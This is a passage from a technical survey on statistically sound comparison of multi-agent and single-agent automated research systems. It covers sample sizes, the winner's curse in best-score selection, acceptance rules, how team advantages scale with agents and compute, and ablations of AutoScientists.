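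Averaging over more runs shrinks the noise. Researchers usually choose the number of runs so that two equal systems appear different only 5% of the time (the 5% level), and a real difference of the expected size shows up 80% of the time (80% power). The number of runs per system is approximately

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\delta^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0010^2 + 0.0010^2}{0.0013^2} \approx 9.3$$

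Here $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the team's and the single loop's results, and $\delta$ is the true gap. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. Rounding up gives ten runs per system, and an exact calculation for small samples gives ten or eleven. Twenty runs of fifty experiments each would take 83 hours of training on one H100, plus the cost of the language models.

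The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| Both systems vary by 0.0010 and the true gap is 0.0013 | 10 |
| The single loop varies by 0.0016 instead | 17 |
| The true gap is only half as large | 38 |
| Each run's final program gets five new training runs | 6 |

The standard deviation of 0.0010 is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.006. Those runs also continued past experiment fifty, where the gap of 0.0013 was measured.

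The calculation also assumes that the single loop varies as much as the team, which nobody has measured on Karpathy's task with the same set-up. Elsewhere, lone agents have varied more. On the protein problem, the single loop's standard deviation was about 1.6 times the team's. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, single runs had an average standard deviation of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.16 for fork-and-flush, again a ratio of about 1.6. The second row of the table applies this ratio to val_bpb. Researchers can check the assumption with a few repeats. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran most of the new methods once, judged them by the variation of the old ones, and then repeated nine cases to see whether the variation was similar.

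The true gap may well be smaller than 0.0013. After fifty experiments, the best scores from the team's three repeat runs averaged about 0.9790, the same as the single loop's score in its one run. Including the team's main run lowers the team's average to 0.9787, a lead of 0.0003 over the single loop. Ten runs per system would probably be too few to detect a difference that small, but they would at least show that it is small.

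The last row of the table takes advantage of the fact that part of the run-to-run variation is seed noise in the final score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, splits the variance of an average score into separate sources of this kind. For a research loop, a simplified version is

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{search}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R\,m}$$

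where $R$ is the number of complete runs and $m$ is the number of times each run's final program is scored. If the total standard deviation is 0.0010 and seed noise is 0.0007, the searches themselves also contribute about 0.0007. Five new scores per final program would nearly remove the seed noise, at a cost of 25 minutes of training per run. But no amount of rescoring reduces the first term, so it can't replace repeating the search.

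On the protein problem, three runs per system were convincing because the average gap was 0.029, about five times the larger of the two standard deviations. On Karpathy's task, three runs per system could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.003 or more.

### Keeping the best of many noisy scores

If an agent tries 16 changes that make no difference, and seed noise is 0.0007, the best of the 16 scores will on average be 0.0012 lower than the program's true score. That is almost as much as the team's lead. With 50 such changes, the average gap would be 0.0016, so the best-so-far curve would keep falling even though the program never improved.

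Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect when some candidates really are better than others. If an agent scores $K$ candidates and picks the best, its score overstates its quality by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}\;\kappa_K, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Here $s$ is how much the candidates truly differ, $e$ is the noise in each candidate's score, and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen). The quantity $h^2$ is the share of the measured variation that is real. If $s$ equals $e$, then $h^2$ is one half, and the best of four candidates on Karpathy's task would look about 0.0005 better than it is.

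Choosing the version with the best score on a small set of questions can greatly overstate its accuracy. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that answered the most questions correctly, for up to twenty generations. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

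A lucky score also affects everything the agent tries next. The new champion may contain a change that does nothing or does harm, and all later programs inherit it. Its recorded score is too good, so real improvements may fail to beat it. If luck lowered a champion's val_bpb by 0.0007, a change that truly improves val_bpb by 0.0005 will usually look like a failure. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution".

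### The acceptance rule in AutoScientists

AutoScientists tries to prevent this by making small improvements succeed with two seeds. Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's measured improvement over the champion and $\sigma$ the seed noise:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } \Delta > 2\sigma \\ \text{train again with a second seed} & \text{if } 0 < \Delta \le 2\sigma \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } \Delta \le 0 \end{cases}$$

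In one repeat run, shortening the network's attention window to a sixteenth of its full length looked helpful with one seed but not the other, and the agents rejected the change.

The system estimates $\sigma$ from these pairs of scores, so it doesn't have to run extra experiments to measure noise. It uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, and stops updating the estimate after five so that the standard doesn't keep changing.

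The rule is less strict than it appears. The table shows how often each system would accept a useless change if the noise is normally distributed.

| Champion's recorded score | Plain loop accepts | AutoScientists accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 26% |
| Too good by one standard deviation of seed noise | 16% | 3% |

When the champion's score is accurate, a useless change has a 50% chance of passing the first test, and the second seed is little more than another coin toss. Once the champion has a lucky score, the rule rejects useless changes much more often, but it also rejects more real improvements.

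A plain loop and a loop with this rule could therefore report different scores even with identical proposals, because only the plain loop keeps a small gain after one measurement. A fair comparison would give both systems the same rule, or retrain both final programs with new seeds and compare only the new scores.

Stricter rules filter out many false improvements. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of updates to predictive models, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that a simple rule accepted were not real improvements. A stricter test reduced that share to at most 1.7%.

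It is less clear that stricter acceptance rules lead to better final programs. None of the rules that Hu and Tang tested beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. The one most like AutoScientists, which confirmed each winner on a second set of questions, finished 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a very strict statistical test led to an average gain of 2.35 points over thirty runs, while keeping the best score led to 7.04. A strict test rejects many small improvements that would have added up. But Hu and Tang reused the same questions throughout, so their second check was less independent than a new training seed.

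An alternative is to search freely and remove the useless changes later. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which tunes spacecraft controllers, measures seed noise before it starts. After the search, it undoes each accepted change separately and rescores the result to find which changes still matter.

### Testing on unseen data and fresh seeds

Retraining with a new seed doesn't remove every kind of luck. Karpathy's task scores all programs on the same held-out text, and the agent uses that score to choose its next change. Over hundreds of experiments, it may accumulate changes that improve the score on this text but don't help on other text. Gao and colleagues therefore describe val_bpb as a development objective, not a final test.

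The usual remedy is to set aside data that doesn't influence the search, as Zou and colleagues did for their final scores. *CoTrace* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, calls the data used for acceptance decisions the "promotion" split so that nobody mistakes it for a test set.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the problem is overfitting and how much is noise. Their research agents entered thirty past data-science competitions. In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. Their average percentile rank did not improve with more time. It was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. In the other version, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, and the rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

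If the agents had been overfitting to the hidden data, picking the final program with another dataset that the search had never used should have helped, but it made almost no difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline, though they expect that overfitting could become a problem with more compute.

Seed luck is probably the bigger concern on Karpathy's task too, because the held-out text contains about 21 million tokens and is much harder to overfit than a set of 16 questions. Still, a final check for both seed luck and overfitting takes little compute. After the search ends, researchers can train each system's final program with several new seeds and score it on new text. They need to do the same with the original program, or the total improvement could still be wrong.

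The unseen test also needs to be large enough. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, the average bias disappeared, but the typical error in a single run's gain was still 5.7 points, down from 15.5. Researchers can't keep using the same test to choose between versions of a system, because it becomes another validation set.

### Comparing whole curves

A final score depends on where the run happens to stop. Two other summaries use more of the best-so-far curve, but each has its own problem.

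The time taken to reach a target can exaggerate small differences between runs when their curves are nearly flat. The numbers below are for two hypothetical runs of the same system.

| Target val_bpb | Run A reaches it at | Run B reaches it at | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | Experiment 10 | Experiment 12 | A is 1.2 times as fast |
| 0.981 | Experiment 20 | Experiment 18 | B is 1.1 times as fast |
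| 0.979 | Experiment 30 | Experiment 55 | A is 1.8 times as fast |
| 0.978 | Experiment 60 | Experiment 58 | About equal |

Someone who chose the target after seeing these curves could report that A was almost twice as fast, even though the system was the same. Choosing the most favourable of many targets is another way to keep the best of many noisy results. Researchers should fix the target before the runs start, perhaps using an earlier pilot run.

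The median can also include runs that never reach the target, as long as more than half of the runs do. If the team's main run is separate from its three repeats, the team has four runs. Three reached about 0.978, at experiments 34, 48 and 54, and the other stopped at 64 without reaching it, so the median is 51. The single loop took 65 experiments, which makes the team 1.3 times as fast instead of 1.9, but the single loop's figure comes from only one run.

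The other summary, the area under the curve, avoids choosing a target. If $b_t$ is the best score after $t$ experiments and the budget is $T$, the area divided by the length of the run is

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t$$

On Karpathy's task, a lower average over the run is better. Systems that improve early and stay ahead get better averages, so the average and the final score can rank systems differently. Zou and colleagues found that AIDE, a tree-search agent, had a better area under the curve than AI Scientist v2 but a worse final result.

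The area depends heavily on the first few experiments, when the scores are furthest from their final values. A system that finds the smaller batch size at experiment 2 instead of experiment 8 gets a better area even if the curves are identical afterwards. This weighting suits a lab that may have to stop early, but not one that wants to know which system will be ahead after a long run. Plotting every run's curve shows both early and late differences, and how much the systems' runs overlap.

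## Does a team's advantage grow or level off with more compute?

Whether a team's advantage grows with more compute depends on how the extra compute is used. If a lab runs more small teams and keeps the best result, the teams' lead over the same number of lone agents tends to grow, on some tasks up to 100 agents. If it puts all the agents into one team, the gains stop at some size, and teams of 100 have done worse than teams of 64. If it lets the search run longer, progress slows for both teams and lone agents, and there is little evidence about which slows more.

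### More teams: dividing up to 100 agents

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use a budget of up to 100 agents. In the first, ordinary best-of-N, the agents all work alone and the best result counts. In the second, they form one large team with a shared forum. The third applies best-of-N to teams, so the agents form several separate teams, usually of ten each, and the best team's result counts.

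The agents worked on twelve tasks with automatic scoring, including speeding up GPU programs, tracing groundwater pollution to its source and filling in missing steps of a computer-checked proof. Each agent had twelve hours, or six on the cybersecurity task. The main language model was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights. Lone agents made about 100 runs at each task, and teams of ten agents made ten or eleven.

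The table shows how far the best team was ahead of the best lone agent when both sides used the same number of agents. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | 10 agents: one team | 50 agents: five teams | 100 agents: ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping underground rock from gravity data | +6% | +6% | +5% |
| Finding a source of groundwater pollution | −4% | +12% | +22% |
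| Graph Node Classification | +14% | +17% | +17% |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | Slightly behind | Slightly ahead | +1% |
| Filling in computer-checked proofs | +90% | +159% | +188% |
| Balancing work across GPUs | −11% | +6% | +9% |
| Choosing which data to label | +2% | +1% | −2% |
| Cybersecurity | +8% | +11% | +17% |
| GPU program: KDA Chunk Forward | +17% | +30% | +40% |
| GPU program: Kimi-Linear Decode | −25% | −4% | −8% |
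| GPU program: SwinMLP | +19% | +30% | +32% |
| Designing a stiff beam | +5% | +2% | +2% |
| Average | +10% | +23% | +27% |

Teams were ahead on eight tasks with ten agents, on eleven with 50 and on ten with 100. Their average lead also grew, but the proof task has a large effect on it. Without that task, the lead was 3% with ten agents, 10% with 50 and 12% with 100, so most of the growth came before 50 agents. Between 50 and 100, the lead grew on seven tasks and stayed level or shrank on the other five.

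The figures for 100 agents are also less certain than those for smaller budgets. Wang and colleagues could estimate the best of five teams by averaging over many different groups of five from their ten or eleven runs. For the best of ten, they had almost no choice of groups, so the result is close to the highest score any team reached. One lucky team could account for much of a lead in the last column.

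The comparison matched the number of agents, but an agent in a team used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as a lone agent, depending on the task. This probably matters less than it sounds, because with 100 lone agents there was little left to gain from further attempts. On every task, the first 50 lone agents supplied at least 81% of the improvement that 100 brought.

### A model of the best of several attempts

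Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simple statistical model. Suppose the scores of individual runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $N$ independent runs is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma\, a_N$$

where $a_N$, the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws, is the quantity $\kappa_N$ from Hu and Tang's formula. Here a lucky draw is useful, because a run that happens to find a better program really does leave the lab with a better program.

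To see how $a_N$ grows, consider the level $u$ that only one draw in $N$ exceeds on average. The largest draw usually lies near it. For a high level $u$, the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds it is about $e^{-u^2/2}/(u\sqrt{2\pi})$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{u^2}{2} + \ln u + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) = \ln N$$

When $N$ is large, the first term on the left is much bigger than the other two, so

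$$a_N \approx u \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$$

A budget of $B$ agents pays for $B/k$ teams of $k$ agents each. If such teams have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the expected best is

$$V_k(B) \approx \mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}$$

Lone agents ($k = 1$) get the most draws, but each draw has a low mean. One big team ($k = B$) gets a single draw, so the logarithm in the second term is zero and the expected score is just the team's mean. Several small teams can have a higher mean than lone agents and still benefit from variation between runs.

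Teams lose little by having fewer draws. The exact value of $a_N$, the expected best of $N$ draws in standard deviations above the mean, is 2.51 for 100 draws and 1.54 for ten. If agents and teams vary equally, the best of ten teams of ten will on average beat the best of 100 lone agents as long as the average team is more than 0.97 standard deviations better than the average agent. For teams of ten, this threshold falls as the budget rises, from 1.30 standard deviations with 20 agents to 0.73 with 1,000.

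On Graph Node Classification, where the agents train a model to sort the nodes of a network into categories, lone agents scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the exact values of $a_N$ give

$$\text{100 agents: } 52.1 + 2.508 \times 11.8 = 81.7$$

$$\text{10 teams: } 79.0 + 1.539 \times 8.5 = 92.1$$

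The ratio is 92.1/81.7, so the predicted gain is 12.7%. The approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is too high for values of $N$ this small. It would give 87.9 and 97.2, a gain of 10.6%.

The measured scores were 81.5 for the lone agents and 95.1 for the teams. Wang and colleagues report the gain as 17.0%, although the rounded scores give 16.7%. The model's predictions were almost exact for the lone agents and three points too low for the teams.

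### Does the model predict a growing lead?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of parallel teams over lone agents grows with the budget, but their own model only partly supports this. The next table applies the model to Graph Node Classification at different budgets, with the exact values of $a_N$.

| Agents | Predicted lead of teams, in points | Measured lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
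| 10 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 10.4 | Not run |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | Not run |

The predicted lead grows quickly at first because going from one team to five helps far more than going from ten lone agents to 50. It then levels off and slowly shrinks because lone agents vary more than teams on this task, so each additional draw eventually helps them more. The prediction for 1,000 agents is only illustrative because it puts the teams slightly above the maximum score of 100.

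If teams and lone agents had the same standard deviation, the lead would keep growing but would never exceed the difference between their means. The lead can grow without limit only when teams vary more than lone agents. Teams varied more on four of the twelve tasks (groundwater, proof, GPU-balancing and cybersecurity), and the measured lead grew between 50 and 100 agents on all four. It grew on only three of the eight tasks where teams varied less.

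The model also gives a way to account for the difference in token use. Doubling the number of lone agents from 100 to 200 would raise their expected best score on Graph Node Classification by less than three points, to 84.5, which would still leave them well behind ten teams.

### Where the model fails

The model predicts the correct winner on nine of the twelve tasks, but it often gets the size of the gain wrong. On the advertising task, lone agents averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9, so the model predicts that the best of 100 agents will score 106.9. The maximum possible score is 100, and the best agent actually scored 77.3. Much of the variation came from runs that failed badly, which increase the standard deviation without making very good runs more likely. The model therefore predicts that teams will be 28% behind, when they were slightly ahead.

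The KDA task has the opposite problem. No single run was extremely bad, but the lone agents' scores clustered just below 12, as if they had reached a ceiling. The model predicts that the best of 100 would score about 15.5, but the measured best was 11.8. The best team reached 16.5. The model predicts a gain of 0.8% for the teams, but the measured gain was 39.8%.

On nine tasks, the model predicted a higher score for the best of 100 lone agents than any of them achieved, so it usually underestimates teams' advantage over lone agents. A better forecast would be based on how often runs score near the top rather than on their overall spread, but that frequency is hard to estimate from the three runs per system that are common in this field.

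The lead also depends on the language model. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model. Teams were ahead at every budget on three tasks, although their lead on SwinMLP shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. Teams and lone agents tied on three others. On the cybersecurity task, lone agents were ahead until both sides reached the maximum score. On the proof task, teams had almost tripled the lone agents' score with the smaller model, but with V4.1 Flash the lone agents were about one point ahead.

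When a model can already do a task well on its own, adding teammates helps little. The team's growing lead in the main experiment may therefore be specific to tasks that are difficult for the model. Labs want to use automated research on difficult tasks, but they can't assume that a lead measured with one model will continue with the next.

A stronger model can also be an alternative to more agents. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents with GPT-5.6-sol, a much more expensive model. At the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On Graph Node Classification, one GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 83.0, better than anything Qwen achieved for the same money. At five times that price, three Qwen teams scored 86.9, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6-sol's 84.6. The stronger model had less to gain from repeated attempts because its scores varied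 little.

### Larger teams

Wang and colleagues also tested single teams of 16 to 100 agents on four tasks. Scores rose with team size at first, but the average score fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, even 100 agents working alone did better than the team of 100.

The drop in score from 64 to 100 agents is based on very few runs, with two teams of each size per task and only one team of 100 on the KDA task. If the extra 36 agents made no difference, the score would still fall on all four tasks about one time in sixteen. The forum was also harder to use in the largest teams. It held thousands of posts, but its index listed only the newest 100 titles and any the agent had not read, while members of small teams could see the whole list. A better index might help large teams, so these results don't establish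 64 agents as a general limit.

The best team size varied between tasks. With 100 agents on the KDA task, ten teams of ten reached 16.5, compared with 14.5 for two teams of 50 and 13.9 for twenty teams of five. On Graph Node Classification, twenty teams of five reached only 77.6, worse than 100 agents working alone. Two teams of 50 both scored 100, the maximum, so either team alone would have beaten ten teams of ten while using half as many agents.

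The best team size can also change with the budget. On three tasks, teams of two to six were best with 20 or 30 agents in total, and teams of ten were best with 50. The model would lead us to expect this, because merging two small teams into a larger one leaves one fewer draw, which matters less when many remain.

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the AutoScientists team on three tasks, from one analyst and one experimenter to five analysts and nine experimenters.

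| Task and score | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which molecules block hERG (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting spike-protein binding from scratch (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Karpathy's task, val_bpb (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

Teams of fourteen agents never produced the best result. On the protein task, each increase in team size made the result worse, and the largest team scored below the single loop's 0.593. On Karpathy's task, two agents did as well as nine in a run of 51 experiments.

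Each team size had one run per task, but the nine-agent team also had repeat runs, which help show which differences between sizes could be chance. On the hERG task, the gap between the nine-agent and fourteen-agent teams could easily be chance, because the nine-agent runs differed from one another by more than that. On the protein task, all three nine-agent runs scored far below the two-agent team, and on Karpathy's task, all three beat the fourteen-agent team.

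If two agents, one analyst and one experimenter, can reach 0.9777, then the team's score in the main AutoScientists comparison doesn't depend on having three groups of agents that pursue different directions. A lab could get the same result with less communication, and perhaps with fewer tokens. However, the two-agent result comes from one run, and the range of scores across the nine-agent runs shows how much luck can affect them.

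Gao and colleagues argue that larger teams still save time. They estimate that if all agents acted simultaneously, two would need about 26 cycles of work to finish their run and nine would need about eight. But in the experiment, the agents took turns because of limited resources, so each could see the results of the agents before it. Nine agents acting simultaneously would have to choose their next steps without those results, and might choose worse ones.

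The case that a team's advantage grows with compute is stronger for very small teams. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three and five agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes any of the games. A team counted as successful if any member completed every level.

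| Agents | Games completed by the team | Games completed by the best of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

Each agent was worth more in a larger team. Each member of a communicating team of three was worth about four independent agents, and each member of a team of five was worth almost seven. On one game, teams of five succeeded in 65% of attempts, while none of 64 lone agents succeeded.

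These averages depend on a few games. The teams of five completed only four different games, and a single game accounts for 3.6 of the 4.6 percentage points for teams of three. The games also suit cooperation unusually well, because finishing a level confirms that a discovery is correct, and other agents can use the discovery immediately. On Karpathy's task, by contrast, a small improvement may only reflect variation between random seeds.

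Wang and colleagues found a less regular pattern among small teams. They compared teams of two to nine agents with the best of an equal number of lone agents on eight tasks. The average team did better in 48 of the 65 combinations of task and size, and its advantage tended to increase up to ten agents. These results and those for larger teams suggest that a team's advantage usually grows over the first few agents, then levels off or falls at a size that depends on the task.

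### Longer searches

A lab can also keep the number of agents the same and give them more time. Wang and colleagues tested this on Graph Node Classification by comparing three ways to use twelve agent-hours.

| Use of twelve agent-hours | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| Two independent agents for 6 hours each, keeping the better result | 57.6 |
| A team of two for 6 hours | 57.4 |

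The lone agent averaged 52.0 after six hours. Doubling the session added only 0.7 points, while adding a teammate added 5.4. Taking the better of two independent agents added 5.6 points, so the team's entire benefit came from having a second attempt, with no measurable gain from sharing.

With two agents, sharing could still raise or lower scores by a few points. There were only ten teams of two, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 8.1 points, which gives their average a standard error of 2.6. The result was much clearer with ten agents working for twelve hours, where the average team scored 79.0 and the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. On this task, at least, sharing needs more agents, more time or both before it clearly improves scores.

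The same caution applies when a lab runs several teams of two. With 120 agent-hours, the best of ten teams scored 75.5, compared with 71.4 for the best of twenty independent agents. However, there were only ten team runs, and the teams' figure is the highest score among them. The statistical model predicts a narrow win for the independent agents, by 71.6 to 69.8.

The six-hour scores come from the first half of twelve-hour runs. An agent that knew it had only six hours might have worked differently, for example by leaving less time for experiments near the end. Agents given only six hours might therefore score slightly higher than these figures, which would make longer sessions look even less useful.

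Tan and colleagues saw similar slowing in other kinds of search. During the second half of their budget, four independent agents improved their average score by only 1.2% on the rectangle problem and 2.4% on the simulated-processor task. At equal spending, a communicating team was 13% ahead of independent agents on a packing problem before the team first cleared its history, but slightly behind them on the rectangle problem.

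Clearing the history restarted progress, though each clearing usually produced a smaller gain than the one before. On the rectangle problem, the three gains were 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the programs were approaching the best possible score. If so, a stronger single agent would eventually catch up simply because the team had little room left to improve.

Teams can also start slowly and overtake later. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, independent agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues call this early disadvantage a "coordination tax". Agents in a team spend tokens reading and writing messages before anyone has discovered much worth sharing. Over the whole run, the teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching a team's final success rate by adding independent agents would have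 taken 3.8 times the tokens used by a team of three, and 4.9 times those used by a team of five.

A team can therefore start behind and pull ahead later, so the result can depend on when the systems are compared. The AutoScientists team also extended its lead when both systems continued from the same program, but each system ran only once, and the starting program was the best one the team had built. None of these experiments shows that a team's lead would grow indefinitely in a longer search.

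There may be no single best balance between longer searches and more attempts. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes agents that kept refining the same approach during long runs and missed better ones that many parallel agents found. The best combination of parallel agents and successive steps differed between tasks. A system that decided during the search when to add agents and when to continue a promising line beat the best fixed combination on four of five tasks.

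### When more agents don't run more experiments

Adding agents helps only if the rest of the system can keep up. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which more than a thousand agents at a time wrote fast GPU programs. The system had to run each program on a GPU to measure its speed. Early in the project, about five requests were waiting per GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time.

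The bottleneck was a lock that reserved a GPU for one agent at a time. The agent held it while the CPU compiled the program and while a command session took 12 to 15 seconds to start, so more agents would only have made the queue longer. The engineers moved compilation outside the lock, made sessions start almost instantly and changed a few other parts of the system. With the same GPUs and the same number of agents, the system then tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour.

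Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does. Their results fit this explanation, but they never varied the number of agents to test it. Several changes also happened at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Another experiment compared a language model with a fixed formula for choosing which earlier program to develop next. After 24 hours, the language model had the better result on 35 of 38 problems, but it had also completed 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15 problems and behind on 23. Its advantage at 24 hours came from keeping more agents at work, which produced more attempts, and not from choosing better programs.

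Even with more than a thousand agents, 73% to 85% of the improvement in the average benchmark score came in the first 15% of the running time. Some of this slowdown comes from the benchmark's scoring. A program's score can't exceed 1, so the same percentage gain in speed adds less to the score once the program is already fast.

Physical equipment makes the limits easier to see. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent its own robot and let the agents share code as they developed control programs for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position and inserting pins into small holes.

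| Task | Time to success with one robot | Time with eight robots | Robot-hours with one | Robot-hours with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Inserting pins | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | More than 1.5 | About 5.3 |

Eight robots finished the tasks a little over twice as fast, but used roughly three times as much robot time. On the pin task, each robot moved for a smaller share of the time as the group grew, because the agents spent longer reading and summarising one another's work. Token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, but much faster from four to eight.

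This experiment doesn't show how much of the faster progress came from sharing, because running eight robots independently would also raise the chance that at least one succeeds early. Comparing the team with the fastest of eight isolated robots would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their team of two.

Extra GPUs had a similarly limited effect on the AutoScientists team's speed. A lab that plans only from its number of agents or GPUs can therefore greatly overestimate how many more experiments it will run.

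Large teams also need all their hardware at once. On the KDA task, one team of 100 required 100 H100 GPUs for testing programs and another 40 GPUs for the language model, all for twelve hours. Ten teams of ten use the same total compute, but they can run one after another on a tenth of the hardware.

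## Which parts of a team produce its gains?

A team differs from a lone agent in several ways. It makes more attempts in parallel, its members see each other's results and discuss proposals, some members have special roles, and the team may regroup when progress stops. Researchers can test which of these differences matter by removing one part, keeping the budget the same and measuring how much worse the team does. Gao and colleagues did this with AutoScientists. On Karpathy's task, every reduced team did worse than both the full team and the single-agent loop. These results show that the nine agents need coordination, but not that they are better than a single agent.

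### What a removal measures

Let $v(S)$ be the improvement that a team achieves when it has the set of parts $S$, and let $N$ be the full set. Removing part $i$ from the full team costs

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Adding the same part to a system that has none of the others gains

$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

The loss from removing a part from a team is guaranteed to equal the gain from adding it to a lone agent only if the parts don't affect one another, and they usually do. For example, an analyst who writes proposals is useless without someone to test them. A large loss after a removal therefore shows that this particular team relies on the part, but not that a lone agent would benefit from it.

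Removing a part also needs to leave the others unchanged, which is difficult when the parts are connected. The table lists the AutoScientists versions and the parts removed from each.

| Version | What the agents lost | Best val_bpb | Worse than full team by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | Nothing | 0.9777 | – |
| No analysts | The three analysts, so the experimenters wrote their own proposals | 0.9817 | 0.0040 |
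| No discussion | Comments, warnings and suggestions, and the discussions that lead to regrouping | 0.9814 | 0.0037 |
| Fixed teams | The choice of their own groups, both at the start and later | 0.9833 | 0.0056 |
| Independent agents | The analysts, discussion, groups, shared champion and shared log | 0.9833 | 0.0056 |
| Single loop, for comparison | – | 0.9790 | 0.0013 |

All of these scores are from the first fifty experiments. The fixed teams continued to 71 without improving further.

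Two of the removals changed more than the named part. The team without discussion also couldn't regroup, so its drop in performance reflects both changes. The team without analysts had five experimenters instead of the usual six, but that difference probably matters little, since a team of two did as well as a team of nine.

The losses from removing each part also can't be added together. Removing the analysts, discussion and flexible groups one at a time produces losses of 0.0040, 0.0037 and 0.0056, or 0.0133 in total. Removing all three together, along with the shared records, produces a loss of only 0.0056. Some of the difference is double counting, because two of the single removals prevent regrouping. But the losses for the analysts and flexible groups alone total 0.0096, which is still more than 0.0056. A lab therefore can't use these figures to work out what share of the team's advantage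 comes from discussion, for example.

### Why one agent beat every reduced team

After fifty experiments, the single loop scored 0.9790, better than any reduced team. The best of the six independent agents reached 0.9833. These agents shared the fifty experiments, so each had about eight, while the single loop could use all fifty to improve one program, which helps explain its better score.

The full team was 0.0056 ahead of the independent agents. The single loop, which involves no communication, was 0.0043 ahead of them, about three-quarters as much. Most of the apparent benefit of the links between agents may therefore come from undoing the harm caused by dividing a small budget between six agents. Sharing a champion does this by letting the agents build on one program again, as a single agent always does.

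Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which the independent agents wasted experiments. The first was duplication, since five of the six agents spent their first one or two experiments discovering the smaller batch size. They estimate that such duplicates used roughly a third of the budget. But the five agents spent at most ten of the fifty experiments on this discovery, and one of them had to make it. Unless there were other duplicates, less than a fifth of the budget was wasted this way.

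The second problem was that later improvements ended up in different programs, because each agent built on its own champion and could not combine its changes with the others'. This may have reduced the team's gains more than the duplicates did, since on Karpathy's task a good final program contains many small improvements.

The team without discussion avoided the second problem because its agents still shared a champion, a log and a list of dead ends. It accepted nine changes and was still improving late in the run. Several groups inferred from the log alone that the network needed more updates in its five minutes of training, so they chose the smaller batch. But different groups tested the same ranges of values, which comments would normally have prevented.

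In the team without analysts, the experimenters did some of the work analysts would have done. Three of the seven accepted changes came from agents who tried directions that another group had closed or skipped. For instance, after one group ran out of ideas about the training schedule, an experimenter returned to the width of a layer that belonged to the architecture group and found two improvements there.

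A partial team can beat a single agent, as three of the four reduced teams did on the hERG task, where the single loop scored 0.800. The single loop also ran only once on each task, and its result on Karpathy's task may have been lucky. Removing parts of a team can't replace comparing the team with a single agent, because a part may be essential to a team that isn't worth building.

### Initial groups and regrouping

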